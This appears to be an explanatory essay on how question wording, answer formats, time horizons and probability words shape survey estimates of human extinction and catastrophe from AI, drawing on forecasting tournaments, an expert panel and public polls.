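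The third possible cause of the drop is the "1 in X" blank. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that people see percentages mainly for things like elections, where the chances are between 5 and 95 percent, and odds mainly for things like lotteries. To him, 0.1 percent feels low and the equal chance of 1 in 1,000 feels high. Someone who thinks that extinction from AI is "possible, but extremely unlikely" could write 1 percent in one box and 1 in 10 million in the other without changing their opinion. The commenter expected the drop to remain even with hardly any examples. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more.

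Respondents also couldn't enter zero in the "1 in X" blank. A graduate who thought extinction impossible could write 0 percent in the first survey but had to make up some enormous X in the second. This can't have moved the median, because such people ranked at the bottom both times, but it would badly distort an average of the values of X.

### Older experiments on small risks

Psychologists had found smaller versions of these effects long before anyone polled the public about AI. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of about 40 causes. For scale, they told some participants that motor accidents kill 50,000 people a year and told others that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were true. The electrocution group generally gave lower estimates for the other causes, but the gap between the groups was much smaller than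 the fiftyfold gap between the two figures. Participants also overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as heart disease.

That study is the closest precedent for the examples, and it suggests that a true comparison figure can shift estimates of rare events without making them accurate. But it doesn't come close to explaining a 750,000-fold difference. Its participants were estimating deaths that happen every year and that they had read about in newspapers, while the graduates had no such experience to constrain their answers.

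Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, 21 percent of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit such an act, 41 percent refused. Counting people made the same risk more frightening, perhaps because clinicians pictured the 20 who would be violent. If a "1 in X" chance has a similar effect, someone filling in the blank to match a mild level of worry will choose a smaller chance than they would in percentages.

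Percentages have a different problem near zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", which arises because answers can't go below 0 or above 100. If a person's vague belief is about 0.01 percent and her answers vary by a point or two, they can only vary upward, so the errors inflate estimates of very unlikely events. In the "1 in X" format, the same vagueness would more naturally take the form of multiples, and her errors could go either way. She might say 1 in 100 one day and 1 in a million the next.

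None of this means that one format is better in general. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments with weather forecasts in which Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood probabilities better than frequencies, contrary to earlier research.

Whatever the format, respondents need enough room to express differences between small chances. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her co-authors compared forecasts on fine and coarse scales. She told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a programme on predicting mass atrocities, that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate and lose the judgements of the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The forecasters were predicting events that soon happened or didn't, so their skill may not extend to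 extinction.

In 2000, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues designed a scale that makes room for very small probabilities while keeping the percentage format. It runs from 0 to 100 percent, with a drawing of a magnifying glass enlarging the part between 0 and 1 percent, so a person can mark 1 in 10,000 as easily as 40 percent. The magnifying glass may itself hint that the answer should be below 1 percent. But the scale presents no events for comparison, and people who think the risk is 20 percent can still say so without feeling that they have misunderstood the question.

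### Separating the blank from the examples

One commenter proposed a replication to separate the effect of the odds format from the effect of the rare examples. Some people would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning. Others would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). A full design would also need groups without examples.

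| Group | Median if only the examples matter | Median if only the blank matters |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | About 5% | About 5% |
| Percentage, examples down to 0.00001% | Tiny | About 5% |
| "1 in X", no examples | About 1 in 20 | Tiny |
| "1 in X", examples down to 1 in 10 million | Tiny | Tiny |

If the drop requires both changes, only the last group will give tiny probabilities. The groups should be new people, who have no earlier answer to revise, so that being asked twice can't affect the results.

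The experiment would be cheap. Suppose the answers within each group have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, so that people typically differ from the average by a factor of a thousand. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be 3 × √(2/50), or 0.6 orders of magnitude. A change that moved answers by even half of the original drop would stand out at five standard errors. (The analysis would have to use ranks or medians for anyone who wrote 0 percent, because zero has no logarithm.)

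Further groups could see lists that end at different probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If each group's median fell just beyond the end of its list, the answers would reflect the list more than people's beliefs about extinction.

### Neither number is the correct one by default

The lower figure may be what the graduates really thought once they understood the scale, since people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and may have done so when they answered 5 percent. But that argument assumes that extinction by 2100 is a rare event, which is the point in dispute. If the true chance were 5 percent, the same people would have been accurate in the first survey and wrong by a factor of 750,000 in the second.

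The 1 in 15 million figure may also be too low. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. His estimate includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so the two are not quite comparable, but the graduates' figure for all causes together is one-fifteenth of his figure for a single natural cause. It implies almost no risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics, let alone AI. Anyone who accepts an estimate close to Ord's therefore can't also accept the graduates' second answer. The graduates had never seen his figure, and an asteroid impact was not among the examples that the organisers are known to have used.

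Rare events with known frequencies would provide better evidence. Karger suggested asking people, in several formats, for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge kills someone, and seeing which answers come closest to the true frequencies. Error is best measured here as the ratio between the answer and the true probability, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes one tiny probability from another. Rodriguez's error on bee stings shrank from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

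He acknowledged that lightning has a base rate and extinction from AI doesn't. He proposed testing methods on intermediate cases first, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, when changes in technology may have made the old records less relevant. It would at least be reasonable to try the method that worked best on those cases on extinction, though nobody could check whether it still worked best there.

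### Whether experts would do the same

Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. The arguments about how those groups would answer it are therefore all indirect.

Expertise in probability doesn't remove the usual distortions. In an early laboratory experiment, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology misjudged small and large probabilities in the same pattern as students. Forensic clinicians with years of practice were also swayed by the lists of options they were given. AI researchers know more about computing than about rare disasters, and those who had never thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines seem no better able than a typical graduate to estimate the probability of extinction.

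Superforecasters have more practice with small numbers. Their percentages for extinction from AI by 2100 already spanned a factor of 100 billion, and their median for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02 percent. Both groups might still give different answers for 2100 with a "1 in X" blank, because the graduates also wrote tiny percentages for 2030 and their answers for 2100 fell sharply when they were given that blank.

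A much smaller drop among experts could still matter. If, as the critic in the comments on the announcement supposed, the "1 in X" format cut superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and experts' by ten thousand, their median estimates for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The experts' median would go from eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. These factors are invented, but they show that if the format affected one group more than the other, it could change the comparison between them as well as the level of concern.

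AI Impacts counters that people who keep thinking about a subject should come across other rare events as they do. If a few comparisons with such events lowered estimates by orders of magnitude, and people kept the lower figures, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have given much lower probabilities than their colleagues. In the 2023 survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

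That is a problem for the idea that comparisons correct a simple mistake, even if some of those researchers thought about AI because they were already worried. But people who read about AI risk rarely see the odds of death by lightning and do see other people's percentages, many of them 10 or more, so their reading may have anchored them toward higher estimates. An experiment could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which researchers see the comparisons.

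### Attempts to ask better questions

The institute took the result as a reason for new research. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat the probability of a very unlikely event as zero, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. Morris compares this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, because the act of measuring changes the result. If Morris is right, any survey about extinction will tend to inflate the answer simply by raising the subject.

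Morris proposes testing whether top forecasters can give very small probabilities that don't contradict one another, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers can know the true probability. The institute was also trying a method from the study of perception, in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. This method avoids asking people for a number they may not have, but their answers still depend on which comparisons the researcher picks.

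One reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking people to choose a band covering a factor of ten, then narrow their answer within it. Respondents would not need to know anything about lightning, and anyone who chose 1 in 100 would have seen that the scale went lower. He also thought people were more likely to write 0.001 percent when they meant 0.000001 percent than the reverse, so most errors at the bottom of the scale would make answers too high.

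Vasco Grilo noted that the tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which means the death of about 99.99994 percent of a population of 8 billion. He suspected that many forecasters had in mind the loss of 99 or 99.99 percent. He wanted the institute to ask about the stages in between, and expected the estimates to fall. They might, but adding steps can lower an estimate by itself, as in the argument over Carlsmith's six premises.

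Pavel Atanasov, one of the institute's collaborators, led the most direct test, an experiment on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. Karger reported in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and he did not know whether the finding would hold. In October 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts still knew of only one observation of the original effect.

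## The 2025–2026 expert panel: scenarios, time horizons and a misread question

A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a project that lets researchers repeat and vary such questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a group of people who answer five or six forecasting questions about AI roughly once a month for three years.

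By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 for the researchers Grace surveyed. But only about 7 percent of the people on the organisers' lists took part, less than half the response rate of Grace's survey. Of those who took part, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave that group less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

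Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The organisers use scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. These rules need a checkable outcome, and no official statistic will show whether AI progress has been "rapid". The organisers therefore planned to settle that question by polling the panel at the end of 2030, and in the first survey, in summer 2025, they asked panelists to predict the result.

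### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

The question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant, and with moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator. With rapid progress, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

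Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a world most like the rapid scenario. But the 23 percent was an expected share of votes, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. A blogger who writes as titotal then worked through an example. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, a 90 percent chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance that it will choose "rapid" by mistake if progress is slower. The chance of a correct "rapid" verdict is 0.23 × 0.9, or about 21 percent, and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.77 × 0.2, or about 15 percent. She should therefore put the chance of a "rapid" verdict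 at about 36 percent, although she thinks the chance of rapid progress is 23 percent.

The question actually asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. If a respondent expects 90 percent of them to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20 percent in the second, her best answer depends on how the organisers score it.

| What someone asks her for | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
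| The chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" | 36% |
| The share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The same share, scored by the size of the error | 20% |

The last two answers differ because an average minimises expected squared error and a median minimises expected absolute error. The organisers score such estimates by squared error, so she can expect to earn the most by answering 36.

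The calculation also works in reverse. If every expert understood the question and had this view of the panel, an average answer of 23 percent would imply an average belief in rapid progress of about 4 percent. If they thought one panelist in ten would choose wrongly in either case, it would imply about 16 percent. If they simply wrote down their own probabilities, their average belief would be 23 percent.

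David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages and weren't followed by a reminder of the question. The organisers had already dropped a different question, about AI in schools, because panelists interpreted it in opposite ways. Nobody knows how many people answered each version of the scenario question, so correcting the report's wording can't show what they believed.

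### The organisers' defence and correction

The organisers defended the question by arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be checked in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger also argued that the format separates a person's own view from the group's view. A panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the other panelists will say.

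titotal replied that one answer cannot separate the two. A person who answers 50 percent may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will choose at random whatever happens. Karger also said that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this question had no large effect on them. titotal accepted this and noted that it was one question out of 18, but also one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

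By early December 2025 the organisers had changed the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. To find out what experts themselves believe, titotal proposed asking for their own probability first, then for the chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid", which the organisers could score.

### The slowest future on offer

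Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000 and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view. As with the lists of answers about television, they may also have taken the range of scenarios as a guide to what well-informed people expect.

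Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He said some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The organisers had also tried a version that described what AI could currently do, but a longer survey can make answers worse.

Even so, the answers can't distinguish a panelist who expected the slow scenario from one who expected much less.

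### Asking again in 2026

In April and May 2026 the organisers asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter definition, under which the system must beat the best human performance. This question is close to the second line of the table above. The organisers can score the probability an expert gives, but it still combines her view of AI with her view of the panel.

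The median expert gave 80 percent. The organisers then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050. Asking the two questions separately improves on the fixed-probability format in Grace's surveys, which suits only people who are nearly sure that the event will occur, but it also makes the results easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises them as a median forecast that AGI will arrive by 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. Her overall chance would reach 50 percent only in about 2057, with linear interpolation between her dates.

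The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be to society by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than one, and 11 percent fell by more than one.

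These people answered twice with no organised debate in between, so their answers give some idea of how much estimates move without one. More than one in ten went down by a whole level. We would expect few to do so if nine months of AI news had caused all the movement. This suggests that much of the individual movement was random or reflected a fresh reading of the question.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

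In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, first assuming slow progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. As in the 2022 tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for three dates.

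Converting the estimates into yearly rates shows how they treat time. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, it covers the four and a half years after the survey. Under rapid progress, the chance of reaching 2031 without a catastrophe is 99 percent, and the chance of reaching 2051 without one is 95 percent. The chance of then getting through the twenty years after 2030 is therefore 0.95/0.99, or about 96 percent, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.21 percent a year (0.9979²⁰ ≈ 0.96).

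| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Yearly risk since the previous date | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly risk since the previous date | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts took the date into account. Their median estimate is about 12 times higher for 2030 if they assume rapid progress, and 5 times higher for the later dates. Under rapid progress, the yearly risk stays level until 2050 and then halves. That could mean the experts expect the danger to ease if humanity survives the first decades with very capable AI.

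But the halving could also come from round numbers. If the median for 2100 had been 15 percent instead of 10, the yearly risk after 2050 would have been 0.22 percent, the same as before 2050. A forecaster who believed the yearly risk was constant would calculate about 15 percent for 2100, but might write 10 to avoid sounding alarmist.

Another problem is that the median for each date may come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters answer for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The first gives 1, 2 and 3 percent, the second 0, 5 and 40, and the third 4, 8 and 10. The medians are 1, 5 and 10 percent, the same as the panel's under rapid progress, but none of the three forecasters gave that set of answers. From 2050 to 2100 the medians rise by 5 points, while the forecasters' own answers rise by 1, 35 and 2 points, a median rise of 2. Researchers can avoid this by calculating each person's yearly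 rate before taking the median.

For a different comparison, the institute took each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and divided it by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 67 percent under rapid progress and 30 percent under slow progress.

The answers for the two scenarios may also differ partly because of how the organisers asked for them. Panelists probably answered for both scenarios in the same survey, and if so, they could see that the organisers were interested in the difference. Someone who thought the speed of progress hardly mattered might still have felt she should give two different numbers. Showing each person only one scenario would reveal how much of the fivefold gap remains.

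The experts' overall estimate depends on how likely they think each scenario is, so neither column gives it. The most obvious weights are the percentages from the misread question, which are 28 percent for slow progress, 49 for moderate and 23 for rapid. If the risk under moderate progress is somewhere between the other two, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be roughly 4 to 8 percent. But those weights are valid only if panelists gave their own probabilities. With 4 percent on rapid progress, the lowest of the readings above, the range would be roughly 2 to 7 percent.

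### A much lower threshold

Another set of 2026 estimates looks far more alarming. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over five years thought 18 of them were more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical measures in place, the number fell to 5. These experts counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as a catastrophe. The 2025–2026 panel's threshold was a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures can differ greatly even if the two groups agree about AI.

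The panel also estimated the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, a much lower threshold. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 percent, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance by 2031. But if the 18 risks in the Queensland figures were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent.

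The risks surely overlap, which would bring the 85 percent down. Harm that builds up over years might not count as a single event in the panel's question. The Queensland experts also assumed that nobody would act. Asking about each risk separately could have raised the total, because people tend to give the named parts of an event a higher combined probability than the whole. The Queensland experts also judged five levels of harm for each risk, from minor to catastrophic. If they had to divide 100 percent among the levels, an expert with no firm view who split it evenly would have given 20 percent to catastrophe.

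### Whether people notice the length of time

Scope insensitivity means giving much the same answer when the quantity asked about changes greatly. The best-known evidence of it for time horizons comes from forecasting tournaments run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the psychologists whose work led to the idea of superforecasters. They asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40 percent for three months and 41 percent for six, while superforecasters gave 15 and 24 percent.

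If the risk were the same in each three-month period, someone who gave 15 percent for the first should give 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent, for six months, and someone who gave 40 percent should give 64 percent. The superforecasters came fairly close. The ordinary forecasters' answers pass the nesting test, but they make sense only if a government with a 40 percent chance of falling in the spring would be almost completely safe in the summer. They more likely judged how shaky the government looked and gave that as a probability, without thinking much about the dates.

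The participants in the 2022 tournament answered for the same three years as the panel. The table shows medians for the two outcomes.

| Tournament medians, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 0.7% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
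| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 3,800 times higher for the last date than for the first, although the period covered was only about ten times as long. This would be strange if the risk were constant, but it is reasonable for a technology that forecasters thought could not kill everyone yet.

Nuclear weapons already exist, so a roughly constant risk is plausible, and the superforecasters' medians for nuclear risk correspond to about 0.06 percent a year up to 2030, 0.07 percent up to 2050 and 0.05 percent up to 2100, averaged over each period. Their answers about a future danger followed a very different pattern. That difference is hard to explain if they were only writing down larger numbers for later dates, and it suggests that they had some picture of when each danger would arise.

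Not every participant was so careful. One recalled seeing forecasts in which an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

The tournament's AI experts were also more worried than the panel's. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent with no assumption about the speed of progress, while the panel's was 10 percent even assuming rapid progress. The dates and definition were nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from who took part or from changes in opinion since 2022.

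### Who responds to the date

Members of the public also give different probabilities for different dates, at least when they see more than one. When the college graduates in the tournament's follow-up answered in percentages, their median probability of extinction from AI was 2,000 times higher for 2100 than for 2030. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50, with answers in words. Roughly one in ten thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and roughly one in five within 50.

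Among the AI safety researchers surveyed in 2020, the median probability of catastrophe was also twice as high for any time as for the next 50 years. The time limit made much less difference among the AI researchers in Grace's survey, whose mean was only slightly lower when the question was limited to the next 100 years.

Differences in expertise do not explain the pattern, since the graduates responded strongly to the date and the AI researchers hardly did. A better explanation is that the graduates, the safety researchers, the tournament participants and the panel all gave answers for several periods, while each of Grace's researchers got only one version of the extinction question. Someone who has just written a number for 2030 and sees a box for 2100 will realise that the second number should be higher. Nothing prompted Grace's researchers to consider how a different time limit would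 change their answer.

The comparison is imperfect because a hundred years may cover nearly all the danger that AI researchers had in mind, while most of the period in which people expect very capable AI to arrive falls between 2030 and 2100. A fair test would randomly assign respondents to three groups and ask each group about a single date, such as 2030, 2050 or 2100. If the groups' answers were much closer together than those in the tables, much of the rise over time would come from seeing the dates side by side.

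### The panel's tests of its own questions

The panel is well suited to such tests because the organisers can give different versions of a question to different members every month. Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they had already tested the order of options within a question and the default values in the interactive charts on which panelists enter forecasts. They planned to report the results later and to experiment with wording and question order. No results seem to have appeared since.

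The tests of default values could matter a great deal, because panelists can answer by dragging points on a chart that already shows past data. In one early question, about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, the organisers showed a current figure of 2 percent. The study behind that figure later revised its estimate to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent. The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030, and it is unknown what the forecast would have been if the chart had started from 4 percent.

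When Bouchard cited the huge drop in the graduates' answers as proof that wording matters, Murphy replied that it reflected a difficulty in measuring low probabilities, a separate issue from the wider effects of phrasing. This was a reasonable defence of the scenario question, where most answers were between 10 and 60 percent, but not of the later forecasts of catastrophe. Their median for 2030 under slow progress was 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250, which is well inside the range where the graduates' answers changed most. There is no sign in the published results that any of the experts answered in the "1 in X" format.

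## Risk stated in words and risk stated in numbers

The panel's experts had to give numbers, but the best-known public statement about extinction from AI contains none. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A longer preamble explained why the statement was so short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and wanted to "open up discussion".

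### What a signature commits someone to

How much priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, how much anyone can do about it and what else needs attention. People with very different probabilities could therefore sign the sentence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent from AI and 0.074 percent from nuclear war. Someone who agreed with both figures would think AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and could sign as readily as a researcher who put the risk from AI at 20 percent. That researcher might refuse to sign if she thought that nothing could reduce the risk or that the campaign would distract from present harms.

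The word "alongside" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) put the exact sentence to students, but its abstract describes those who agreed as wanting "the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war", which is a stronger claim. The headline of the Center's press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is stronger still, and a reader could easily take it as a statement about probability.

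### The same sentence put to four groups

At least four surveys have asked people whether they agree with the sentence.

| Who answered | When | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| American voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

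Rethink Priorities ran the June poll a few days after the statement came out. The polling company YouGov ran the July poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for slower AI development. The institute reported its results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*.

The answer options might explain the 11-point gap between two large polls of nearly the same population, taken less than seven weeks apart, which is too large to be sampling error. In the June poll, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. Among those who took a side, 69 percent agreed, so if the July poll offered no neutral option, that alone could account for the difference. Voters also differ from adults in general, and the AI Policy Institute's other questions, which dealt with catastrophes and with whether to trust technology executives, may have influenced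 the answers.

The students could choose "neutral", and the margin of error on their 40 percent is about six points. Age probably explains part of the gap between the students and the public, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though most of that group still agreed. Recruitment probably pushed the students' figure up slightly, because computer science students were overrepresented and Hirabayashi and colleagues found that students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree.

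The 2026 audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and had answered a question about the probability of extinction just before reading the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the 93 percent might also reflect a growing willingness to prioritise AI risk as the technology advances. The comparison can't support that, because the audience also differed from the students and the voters in who they were, why they were there and what they had just read.

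Two of the surveys also asked for a probability, so we can compare it with agreement. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the sentence, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or more. At least 36 percent of the audience must therefore have agreed while putting the risk below 40 percent. Among American adults in June 2023, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15 percent, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people gave exactly zero. Even if the 59 percent who agreed were the 59 percent who gave the highest probabilities, some of them would have given 15 percent or less.

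### Four months of American polls

Other wordings gave very different impressions of American opinion in the same few months.

| When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause extinction, answered in words | 66% said "not at all likely" |
| By May 2023 | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% said it does |
| June 2023 | The percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
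| July 2023 | Whether AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race | 76% said it could |

The April and June figures both come from Rethink Priorities, which weighted each sample to match the American population. If opinion had not changed between the two surveys, and people ranked in the same order on both questions, about 16 percent of adults would have called extinction "not at all likely" in April and given it a probability of 15 percent or more in June.

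That calculation probably exaggerates the effect of switching from words to numbers. Rethink Priorities asked in April about the next 10 and the next 50 years, and the 66 percent may refer to the shorter period, while the June question ran to 2100, 77 years away. The June respondents also read that extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the longer period and the reminder would need a very large effect to move so many people from "not at all likely" to a 15 percent chance. Rethink Priorities warned that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies, and expected the answers to depend heavily on the question and the options.

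### "Unlikely" has no fixed number

Survey designers often define probability words with numbers to prevent this kind of confusion, but their definitions differ. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues used "unlikely" for 10 to 40 percent in a question about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions. On the form at the Harvard talk, "unlikely" meant 5 to 20 percent, and "possible but unlikely" meant 20 to 40 percent. On the official scale for American intelligence reports, 5 to 20 percent is "very unlikely". A 7 percent risk is therefore "unlikely" on the Harvard form and "very unlikely" on the other two scales.

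One figure in the paper by Grace and colleagues labels 0 to 20 percent "quite likely" and 81 to 100 percent "quite unlikely", presumably by mistake.

The labels may have affected the probabilities the Harvard audience gave. Someone who thought extinction from AI was "possible but unlikely", and had no number in mind, would have found that phrase beside 20 to 40 percent and could have chosen that range. The median AI researcher, who filled in a blank with no labels, wrote 5 percent. A Harvard respondent who believed the probability was 4 percent had to tick a box marked "very unlikely or impossible", which sounds more dismissive than a 1 in 25 chance of human extinction.

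### Experiments on probability words

In 1986 Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and three colleagues measured how vague such words are. They showed people pairs of spinners, each displaying a probability as a coloured area, and asked how much better a word such as "doubtful" described one than the other. From these judgements they worked out a curve for each person and word, which gives every probability *p* a value μ(*p*) between 0 (the word does not fit at all) and 1 (it fits completely). For one person, "doubtful" might have μ(0.1) = 1, μ(0.3) = 0.5 and μ(0.6) = 0.

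The curves differed greatly between people, but each person's curves were stable and predicted fairly well which of two words that person would choose for a given spinner. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of later research, reports that most studies also find that each person uses such words consistently but differently from other people, although context can change how one person uses a word. So two researchers may both call extinction from AI "unlikely" while disagreeing about its probability, or choose different words for the same probability.

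The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" only for probabilities above 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and write down the probabilities they thought the words expressed. The answers differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even when readers had the definitions in front of them. A later study repeated the experiment in 24 countries. According to Budescu (2016), people in every sample took the statements to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the panel had intended.

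People read words for low probabilities as higher than the writer meant, which matters for small risks. Medicine provides an extreme example. European rules for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review covering 24 studies and 145 terms, found that people took "rare" to mean 10 percent on average, at least 100 times the rate in the rules. They took "very likely" to mean 84 percent on average, which is below the range that climate reports use for the term.

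Professionals disagree about their own vocabulary too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one applied it to an 8 percent chance. They may use the word this way because they consider even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche to be high. Similarly, a person could reasonably call a 5 percent risk of extinction "high" and mean that it is intolerable.

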